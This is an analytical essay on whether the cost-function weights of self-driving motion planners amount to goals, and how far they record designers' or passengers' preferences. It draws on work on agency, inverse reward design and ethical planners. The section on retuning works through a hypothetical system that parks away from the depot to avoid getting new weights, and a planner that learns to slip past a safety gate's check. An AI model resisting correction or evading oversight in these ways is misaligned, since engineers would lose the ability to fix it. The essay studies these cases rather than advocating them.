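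For a single decision, the chooser picks option i with a probability proportional to exp(−βJᵢ), where Jᵢ is the option's cost and β measures competence. An erratic car might pass the cyclist wide 80% of the time and follow the other 20%. With weights of (1, 1, 2) on delay, discomfort and closeness, its score at the best-fitting β is about 0.59, out of a maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With (1, 0.1, 4) the score is 0.60, and with (1, 1.5, 1.6) it is 0.56. A car that always passes wide scores 1.10 with all three sets of weights. The measure can therefore give strong evidence that a car's driving is directed at something like a quick, comfortable and safe pass, but almost no evidence of how the car weighs delay, discomfort and closeness against each other.

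Multiplying the utility function by a constant doesn't change the measure's score, just as multiplying all of a planner's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the driving. A system also scores zero for any utility function that its decisions can't affect.

Suppose the planner's trajectories appear on a screen that nobody looks at. The planner can still get the maximum score for minimising the cost J on its simulated trajectories, but it scores zero for the real gap to the cyclist. If a driver starts following the screen, the planner's decisions affect the real gap, and that score can rise.

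MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure scores a system that always does the worst possible thing as highly as one that always does the best, and they suggest giving the former a negative score instead. A separate problem is that any car that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for the utility function that Shah's construction builds from its policy. The measure is therefore informative only when the analyst excludes such functions.

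If agency is only a matter of prediction, the question of whether a planner is an agent may have no single answer. The AI alignment researcher Alex Flint concludes from the intentional stance that nothing, not even a person, definitely is or isn't an agent. But he endorses a comment by Shah that this view is insufficient for AI alignment. Shah argues that anyone who accepts the view should conclude that the risk from AI was never really about agency. Similarly, it is more useful to ask how a self-driving car would behave if something changed than to ask whether its planner is an agent.

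### If the brakes became weaker

Kenton and colleagues use this kind of question to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. The rock in the pipe would stay as it is if the pipe became wider.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. On a dry road it can brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The road then becomes slippery, which halves the braking to 4 m/s² and doubles the stopping distance to 50 metres.

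If the planner's model still assumes a deceleration of 8 m/s² and the planner brakes as late as it can, the car starts braking 25 metres away and hits the lorry at about 51 km/h. Replanning doesn't prevent this, because each new plan starts from the car's real position and speed but uses the same wrong braking figure. The planner's policy hasn't adapted, so the planner isn't an agent by this definition.

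If another program in the car estimates the tyres' grip and updates the planner's model, the same solver with the same weights then starts braking 50 metres away. A simpler device such as a thermostat cannot adjust in this way. Kenton and colleagues consider a heater altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold, because the thermostat has no model to update. However, its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

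They treat systems trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally isn't, because it is frozen. A learned driving network may still brake earlier when it detects a slippery road, if its training included such roads. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether the slippery road is a change in the effects of the car's actions or just another observation that a fixed policy responds to.

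For a car, the answer therefore depends on what one includes in the system.

| System | What happens when the grip halves | Does its policy adapt? |
|---|---|---|
| Solver with a fixed model | it still plans to brake 25 metres away | no |
| Car that estimates grip | it updates the model and brakes 50 metres away | yes, for changes the model can represent |
| Car with its engineers | they notice the late braking and change the model, the weights or both | yes, for changes the engineers notice and can fix |

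The goal one would attribute also changes with the system being considered. For the solver with a fixed model, it is a low value of J on simulated trajectories. For the car that updates its model, it is closer to a low value of J on the road. For the car together with its engineers, it is whatever the engineers look for when they test the driving, and they will change J if that gets them more of it. A weight that helps define the solver's goal is therefore one of the larger system's means of getting good driving. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

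Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to evolve towards a predictable target configuration, without dividing it into an agent and its surroundings. A lane-keeping car meets this definition if it returns to the centre of its lane from many starting positions. In the earlier double-integrator example, the control law u = −y − v meets it too, although no quadratic cost with non-negative weights on position and sideways speed makes that law optimal. A system can therefore be an optimising system in Flint's sense without minimising a cost function of this kind. Kenton and colleagues object that this account doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent.

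An MPC car contains two such processes. In each cycle, the solver improves its plan until the cost stops falling. Over many cycles, the car moves towards its destination while correcting for what other road users do. The essay *Selection vs Control* makes a similar distinction between two kinds of optimisation. In selection, an algorithm builds a possible solution, evaluates it and tries again, so the solver can discard thousands of bad trajectories at no risk. In control, a system steers events in the world as they happen, so the car can't take back a bad overtaking manoeuvre. The cost function describes the selection directly, but how well it describes the control depends on everything else in the loop.

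### Would the planner resist retuning?

Shah discusses Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems with goals will express those goals as utility functions and protect the functions from modification. If a planner's weights were an agent's goals, for example, an agent that values wide gaps might protect the weight on closeness, because it could expect fewer wide gaps if somebody reduced that weight. Shah points out that this argument assumes goal-directed behaviour from the start, so it can't show that a system has goals.

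Suppose engineers plan to change a car's weights tonight. The planner compares trajectories that last five or ten seconds, and tonight's change adds nothing to the cost of any of them. Even if the new weights arrived in three seconds' time, an ordinary planner would ignore them, because its simulation assumes that the car will follow the chosen trajectory to the end. Protecting the weights would require three things that such a planner lacks:

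- a cost function that includes driving after the change
- a model that predicts how the new weights would alter that driving
- at least one option that makes the change less likely

A system with all three could behave very differently. Suppose parking at the depot, where engineers would install new weights, costs 10 points and parking elsewhere costs 30. A planner that counts only these costs chooses the depot. A system with all three also counts the next month's driving, which the new weights would make 100 points worse as measured by the old ones. The depot then costs 110, so the system parks elsewhere and keeps its old weights.

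Richard Ngo's 2020 account of goal-directed systems, included in Kenton and colleagues' survey of definitions, lists six traits: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. A motion planner does well on flexibility, because it may replan ten times a second. It also plans, and can take a step that is useful only for what follows, such as slowing down to let another car pass before moving over. But its scale is a few seconds, and its self-awareness is limited, because its model includes the car's width and braking but not the software that drives it.

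Greater skill at planning wouldn't fill these gaps. A chess program can beat any person while searching only legal moves, and it doesn't look for ways to stop its programmer from changing the value it gives to a knight. Similarly, a better solver would find better trajectories, but it wouldn't find that it could save time by emailing other drivers to ask them to stay home, because it compares only trajectories.

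Engineers could add some of the missing pieces without meaning to, for example by using a terminal cost learned from recorded driving. Suppose they train it on months of driving scored with the old weights, and cars near the depot usually received new weights soon afterwards. The terminal cost might then be higher near the depot, which would bias the planner slightly toward staying away, although no part of the software represents retuning. This would require a terminal cost that covers a very long period, so it is unlikely in a planner whose terminal cost covers only the next minute.

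Safety gates are a more realistic example. On the road with the solid centre line, the planner with weights of (1, 1, 1.2) proposes the tight pass, which has a cost of 5.8, instead of following the cyclist, which has a cost of 7. Suppose a separate gate rejects this pass and brakes hard, at a cost of 12. If the planner's model leaves out the gate, the planner may propose the same pass in every cycle, and the gate will overrule it each time. If engineers add the gate to the model, the tight pass has a cost of 12, so the planner follows the cyclist.

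Kenton and colleagues analyse a general version of this case, in which a human can override an agent's decisions. They note that an agent that ignores how the override works will usually make worse decisions. In the cyclist example, taking the gate into account makes the car smoother and safer. But it also gives the planner an incentive to avoid being overruled, so the planner might choose a trajectory that squeezes past the cyclist and passes the gate's check, if one were available.

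Retuning the weights can be dangerous while the car is moving. If new weights arrive when the car is beside a lorry, halfway through overtaking, the lowest-cost trajectory may now be to brake and drop back into a gap that has closed. The cost function has no term for avoiding retuning at such a moment, so the engineers have to do it while the car is parked.

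## Do the weights show what the designers or passengers want?

People chose a planner's weights for a reason, so the weights might reflect what those people want, even if the planner has no goals of its own. This is hard to check on a finished car, because engineers who tune by trial and error keep any numbers that work. Some researchers have worked out how to use such weights as evidence of what people want, while others have tried to build values into the weights from the start.

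### Treating the weights as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The robot works when she tests it on ground that has only dirt and grass, but later it encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

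Inverse reward design treats the programmed function as a clue to what Alice wanted instead of as a definition of it. The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the programmed weights, w̃, and the training situations, M̃, in which the designer tested them.
2. Work out how the robot behaves there with those weights, and total each feature of its behaviour, such as metres of grass crossed. Call the list of totals φ̃.
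3. For each possible list of true weights, w\*, calculate how good this behaviour really is, which is w\*·φ̃.
4. Assume that the better the behaviour is by the true weights, the more likely the designer was to choose w̃.
5. Use Bayes' rule to turn this into a probability for each possible w\*.

In symbols, the assumption in step 4 is

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

In words, the probability that a designer who wants w\* will program w̃ rises exponentially with the true reward that the robot earns in the training situations. The number β measures the designer's skill. At zero the designer picks weights at random, and at high values the designer nearly always picks weights that work well. Step 5 then gives

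P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) exp(β w\*·φ̃) / Z(w\*),

where P(w\*) is the probability before seeing the programmed weights. Z(w\*) adds up the same exponential for every list of weights that the designer could have programmed, so an objective that gives every behaviour a high score gains no advantage.

The programmed numbers affect the result only through the behaviour they produce. Suppose an engineer programs weights of (1, 1, 2) on delay, discomfort and closeness, tests the car only behind the cyclist, and approves the wide pass. The table considers three possible sets of true weights, all equally probable at the start. It uses costs instead of rewards, sets β to 1, and assumes that a third of the weightings the engineer might have programmed lead to each of the three trajectories.

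| Possible true weights | True costs (follow, wide, tight) | Chance of programming a wide pass | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 2) | 7, 6, 9 | 0.71 | 45% |
| (1, 0.1, 4) | 6.1, 5.3, 16.1 | 0.69 | 44% |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | 7, 4.5, 3 | 0.18 | 11% |

The weights in the file are barely more probable than a set that gives closeness forty times the weight of discomfort. But the test is evidence against the third set, because an engineer who wanted those weights would have preferred the tight pass.

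If a trade-off never arises in tuning, the calculation gives no information about it. Suppose the cost function also has a term for closeness to horses, but the engineer's test roads have no horses. The term is then zero for every trajectory, so its true weight is multiplied by zero and drops out of both the exponential and Z. Every possible true weight stays as probable as it was before, whatever number the file contains.

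Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave these probabilities to simulated robots, which then chose the route with the best worst-case result across the plausible objectives. These robots entered the lava less often than robots that maximized the programmed reward as written. However, robots this cautious also avoid unfamiliar things that might be good. The experiments used no human designers, so they don't show whether real engineers choose weights the way the formula assumes.

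The calculation can throw away information about what the designers want. If the team set the weight on horses after talking to riders, the weight is evidence of what the team wants even though no horse appeared in the tests. The method therefore suits weights that somebody adjusted until the driving looked good, but not weights that somebody worked out from reasons.

The method can also account for a planner's own errors, because step 2 uses a model of how the robot behaves. Suppose that model is the real planner, and someone raised its collision weight to offset a faulty predictor. The method then reaches the same conclusion as it would from the original weight with an accurate predictor, because both produce the same driving. However, the experiments used a model of a robot that plans almost perfectly.

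### Setting weights for one situation at a time

If weights are evidence about an objective, designers don't have to find one set that works everywhere. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method that lets people set different weights for each environment, then multiplies the likelihoods from all the environments to estimate the common objective. On this approach, different weights for the same term don't imply that the designer's values changed between roads.

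Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people who set weights for routes across a grid, and 60 who set weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Each person used sliders to set weights both for one environment at a time and for all the environments together. Working on one environment at a time took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting objectives had 69.8% lower regret (the reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments.

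However, the researchers showed participants a path produced by a hidden reward function and asked them to reproduce it, so the participants weren't expressing their own preferences. This made the results measurable, but it left out the designer's task of deciding what good behaviour is.

Another experiment, with 80 people, varied how many weightings produced the desired path. When many weightings worked, people finished faster, but the objective inferred from their weights did worse in new environments. Weights are therefore least informative about what the designer wants when they are easiest to tune.

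He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, apply this to driving with software that looks for informative roads. The simulated car has to merge into the left lane of a three-lane motorway with two other cars and two traffic cones. Its reward function weights six features: speed, control effort, lane position, closeness to cars, closeness to obstacles, and leaving the road. After each design, the software considers 500 weightings that are plausible given the designer's choices so far. It then proposes whichever of 64 candidate roads should narrow down the weightings most. The designer watches the car drive on that road and revises the weights.

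Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution produced 36 designs using this method and two others, in which the software proposed either random roads or the most crowded ones. He and Dragan then tested the designs on roads that the experts hadn't used, counting violations of seven criteria, including collisions, leaving the road and uncomfortable control. Designs made with the informative roads had the fewest violations on average. Crowded roads were less useful, probably because earlier revisions had already dealt with their difficulties. One of the informative roads was nearly empty, but the car crashed there with the current weights.

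The experts were designing for their own driving preferences, so this is better evidence about designers than the slider studies. It shows that weights a designer has approved can still produce driving that the same designer rejects on the next road, so approval covers only the roads the designer has seen. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about trial and error, and proposes that software should ask designers to compare whole reward functions.

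He and Dragan also assume that the planner and its model of the world work properly, so their study leaves out changes designers make to compensate for a faulty predictor.

### Choosing weights to express values

Some engineers start with values and derive weights from them. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match the parts of a planner to ethical theories. A cost function corresponds to consequentialism, which judges an action by its results, and a hard constraint corresponds to deontology, which judges an action by whether it breaks a rule. Virtues such as care can appear as different weights in different vehicles. A taxi might give more weight to its passengers' comfort, and an ambulance might leave a wider margin around pedestrians.

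In one of Gerdes and Thornton's simulations, an object blocks the car's lane. If the lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops behind the object and stays there. If crossing a boundary only adds a cost, the car can go around, and the costs assigned to the oncoming lane and the hard shoulder determine which side it uses. They recommend hard constraints for avoiding collisions and costs for most traffic law, since drivers already weigh traffic law against other aims when they cross a line to pass a parked van. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, a Stanford thesis, uses the same mapping to connect safety, legality and mobility to planner design.

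This mapping shows that weights can express values, but not that any particular weight does. Gerdes and Thornton themselves allow for both. They give a cost function with two terms,

J = C₁ Σ eᵢ² + C₂ Σ (δⱼ₊₁ − δⱼ)²,

where e is the car's distance from its path and δ is the steering angle. They write that an engineer can choose C₁ and C₂ to reflect actual costs, or use them as "tuning knobs". Rapid steering wears out the steering motor, so an engineer who knows the price of that wear could calculate C₂ from it. Another engineer might raise C₂ to the same value because the car wobbled, and the equation would be identical.

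Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, go further and give each weight the name of an ethical principle. For every candidate trajectory, their planner estimates the risk to each road user, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm on a scale from 0 to 1. It then combines four terms:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

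- J_B is the average risk to everyone.
- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of people.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however improbable, raised to a power γ.
- J_R discounts the risk to people who are responsible for it, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

A separate limit excludes any trajectory whose risk is too high, unless every alternative is also unacceptable.

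The researchers gave all the principles equal weight as an example. They decline to recommend specific weights because they think these should come from a social consensus and may differ between countries and individuals. They report no runs with other weights, so their results can't show how much the driving depends on the weights.

The researchers compared an ethical planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios. A "selfish" planner considered only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, the ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's. Other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced less risk than they did with the selfish planner. In the simulated accidents, however, the harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar for both planners, which the researchers attribute to imprecise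 risk estimates and a small number of accidents.

Equal weights don't make the principles equally influential. Suppose trajectory X has an average risk of 0.002, a difference in risk of 0.002 and a greatest possible harm of 0.6, and trajectory Y has values of 0.006, 0.008 and 0.55. The greatest possible harm is raised to the power γ. If γ is 1, X costs 0.604 and Y costs 0.564, so the planner picks Y, although its average risk is three times as high. If γ is 10, X costs about 0.010 and Y about 0.017, so the planner picks X. Changing γ reverses the decision even though γ isn't one of the researchers' ethical principles. They introduced it because J_M, the term for the greatest possible harm, doesn't account for probabilities, which are usually low.

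The responsibility term shows that a formula can also fail to carry out its designers' stated intention. The researchers gave this term the weight w_B so that the planner would never gain by endangering someone who is responsible for a risk. But in the published formulas, J_B divides the total risk by the number of people, while the responsibility term, J_R, doesn't. With ten people on the road, a person's risk R adds w_B × 0.1R through J_B. If that person's responsibility is 0.2, the responsibility term subtracts w_B × 0.2R, so together the two terms reward a higher risk to that person. The researchers clearly didn't want this, and their software may divide both terms. They left the responsibility term out of the simulations because the simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the tests couldn't have revealed the problem.

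### A passenger asks for a gentler ride

Passengers could also influence the weights directly. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026), a passenger types a request and a language model converts it into six whole numbers between 0 and 10, for speed, acceleration, steering rate, steering angle, lane position and collision risk. The passenger sees a plain description of the planned change and can reject the change before the car applies it.

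The researchers tested eight requests in a simulated merge into busy traffic. The table shows four of them, with the numbers the language model chose for the two terms that penalise rough driving.

| Request | Acceleration weight | Steering-rate weight | Average acceleration (m/s²) | Average steering rate (rad/s) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm feeling dizzy" | 7 | 7 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
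| "…drive normally" | 5 | 5 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 3.50 |
| "Be conservative" | 6 | 6 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 3.14 |
| "…please be quick" | 2 | 3 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 3.52 |

The weights changed as expected, but the driving changed only partly as expected. The dizzy passenger's car was slower than in the normal ride, but it accelerated and steered more, even though the language model had predicted gentler turns. The hurried passenger's car was faster, but its merge took 10.0 seconds, only slightly less than the 10.4 seconds for the cautious passenger's car. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues conclude that comfort requests lowered acceleration and steering rates, but these figures don't support that conclusion. The differences are small, and the study gives only one average for each request, so chance may explain some of them.

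The software converts the numbers from 0 to 10 into the planner's weights. It divides each number by the average of all six and multiplies the result by a constant that an expert tuned by hand, such as 300 for lane position and 0.1 for steering rate. Neither the dizzy passenger nor the hurried passenger had asked for a change in how the car treats collisions, and both got a 5 for collision risk, but the resulting weights were 86 and 115.

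In a second test, the researchers described the situation instead of a wish. In one description, the car had already merged and there was no immediate risk of collision. The resulting weights suited a clear road, so the car crashed when the researchers used them from the start of a merge in front of an uncooperative driver. Switching between cautious and assertive weights at the right moment avoided the crash.

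The researchers wrote the requests themselves and report no study with passengers. Their system makes it easier for a person to influence the weights, but a passenger who confirms the description is approving a sentence about gentler turns. That is little evidence that the passenger wants the six weights or the ride that follows.

### Who chose it, whom it serves and who would accept it

Saying that a weight shows "what people want" may refer to what the person who chose it wants, what the people whose interests it serves want, or what trade-off the chooser would accept if someone spelled it out. These can differ for the same weight.

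In the dizzy passenger's car, the passenger made a request, a language model output a 7, and an expert had already chosen the constant that the 7 multiplies, so no single person chose the resulting weight. On most cars an engineer chooses every weight and is responsible for it, but the weights need not reflect the engineer's own preferences, because the engineer may be following a manager's instructions or a regulator's rule.

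The people a weight serves often have no part in choosing it. A weight on closeness to cyclists protects cyclists but makes passengers' trips longer. Geisslinger and colleagues cite evidence that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to shift risk onto others. If a manufacturer lowered the closeness weight for this reason, the weight would reflect a real preference of its customers, but cyclists would face more risk. The 2025 study that gave separate weights to a policymaker, a driver and a cyclist identifies whose interests each weight represents, but it doesn't show that those people would agree to the numbers.

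People can endorse a weight only if it is stated in a form they understand. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, treat informed consent, the acceptance of risk and the explicit identification of ethical principles as primary concerns. Nobody can give informed consent to "closeness: 2", but a cyclist could consent or object to a car passing 20 cm closer to save its passenger three seconds. Some of the people who choose weights would reject their own choices if they saw them in this form. The researchers whose reward functions allowed more crashes than a drunk teenager causes had chosen the numbers themselves, but it is hard to believe they would have defended the crash rate.

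### When a weight does carry a preference

A weight can record a preference if it meets four conditions:

- Its cost term measures a result that the person cares about, in units that the person understands.
- Somebody asked the person about the trade-off itself, and the person accepted some offers and refused others.
- An engineer calculated the weight from the answers, and stored any correction for the planner's faults separately.
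- The weight predicts the person's choices in new situations.

Suppose a city asks a panel of residents how long a car should wait to give a cyclist more room. When the gap is about a metre and the car is doing 30 km/h, the panel accepts a one-second delay for an extra 10 cm but refuses a two-second delay. A metre of gap is therefore worth between 10 and 20 seconds of delay. If delay has a weight of 1 per second, an engineer can give the gap a weight of 15 per metre and note the range.

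If this weight holds for somewhat larger changes, an extra 30 cm of gap is worth between 3 and 6 seconds to the panel, so the panel should accept a delay of 2 seconds for it and refuse a delay of 7 seconds. The city can test this by showing the panel videos of both cases on a road that nobody used to set the weight. It can then repeat the questions for rain or a speed of 60 km/h. If the answers no longer fit, the engineer may need a cost term that combines the gap with speed or grip.

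None of the studies above meets all four conditions. He and Dragan's study comes closest on new situations, because its experts pursued their own preferences and the researchers checked the designs on other roads. But in those checks the researchers counted violations and did not ask the experts about trade-offs in seconds or metres. The price of a worn steering motor could meet all four conditions more easily than the value of a cyclist's safety, because the motor's price appears on an invoice and the manufacturer pays all of it.

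A weight that meets the conditions may still be wrong for the planner. If the car passes closer than it predicts, a planner with a weight of 15 will leave less room than the panel asked for. The engineers can keep the 15 in the score used to grade the car's driving and tune the planner's weight separately, as in the BMW study with two sets of weights.
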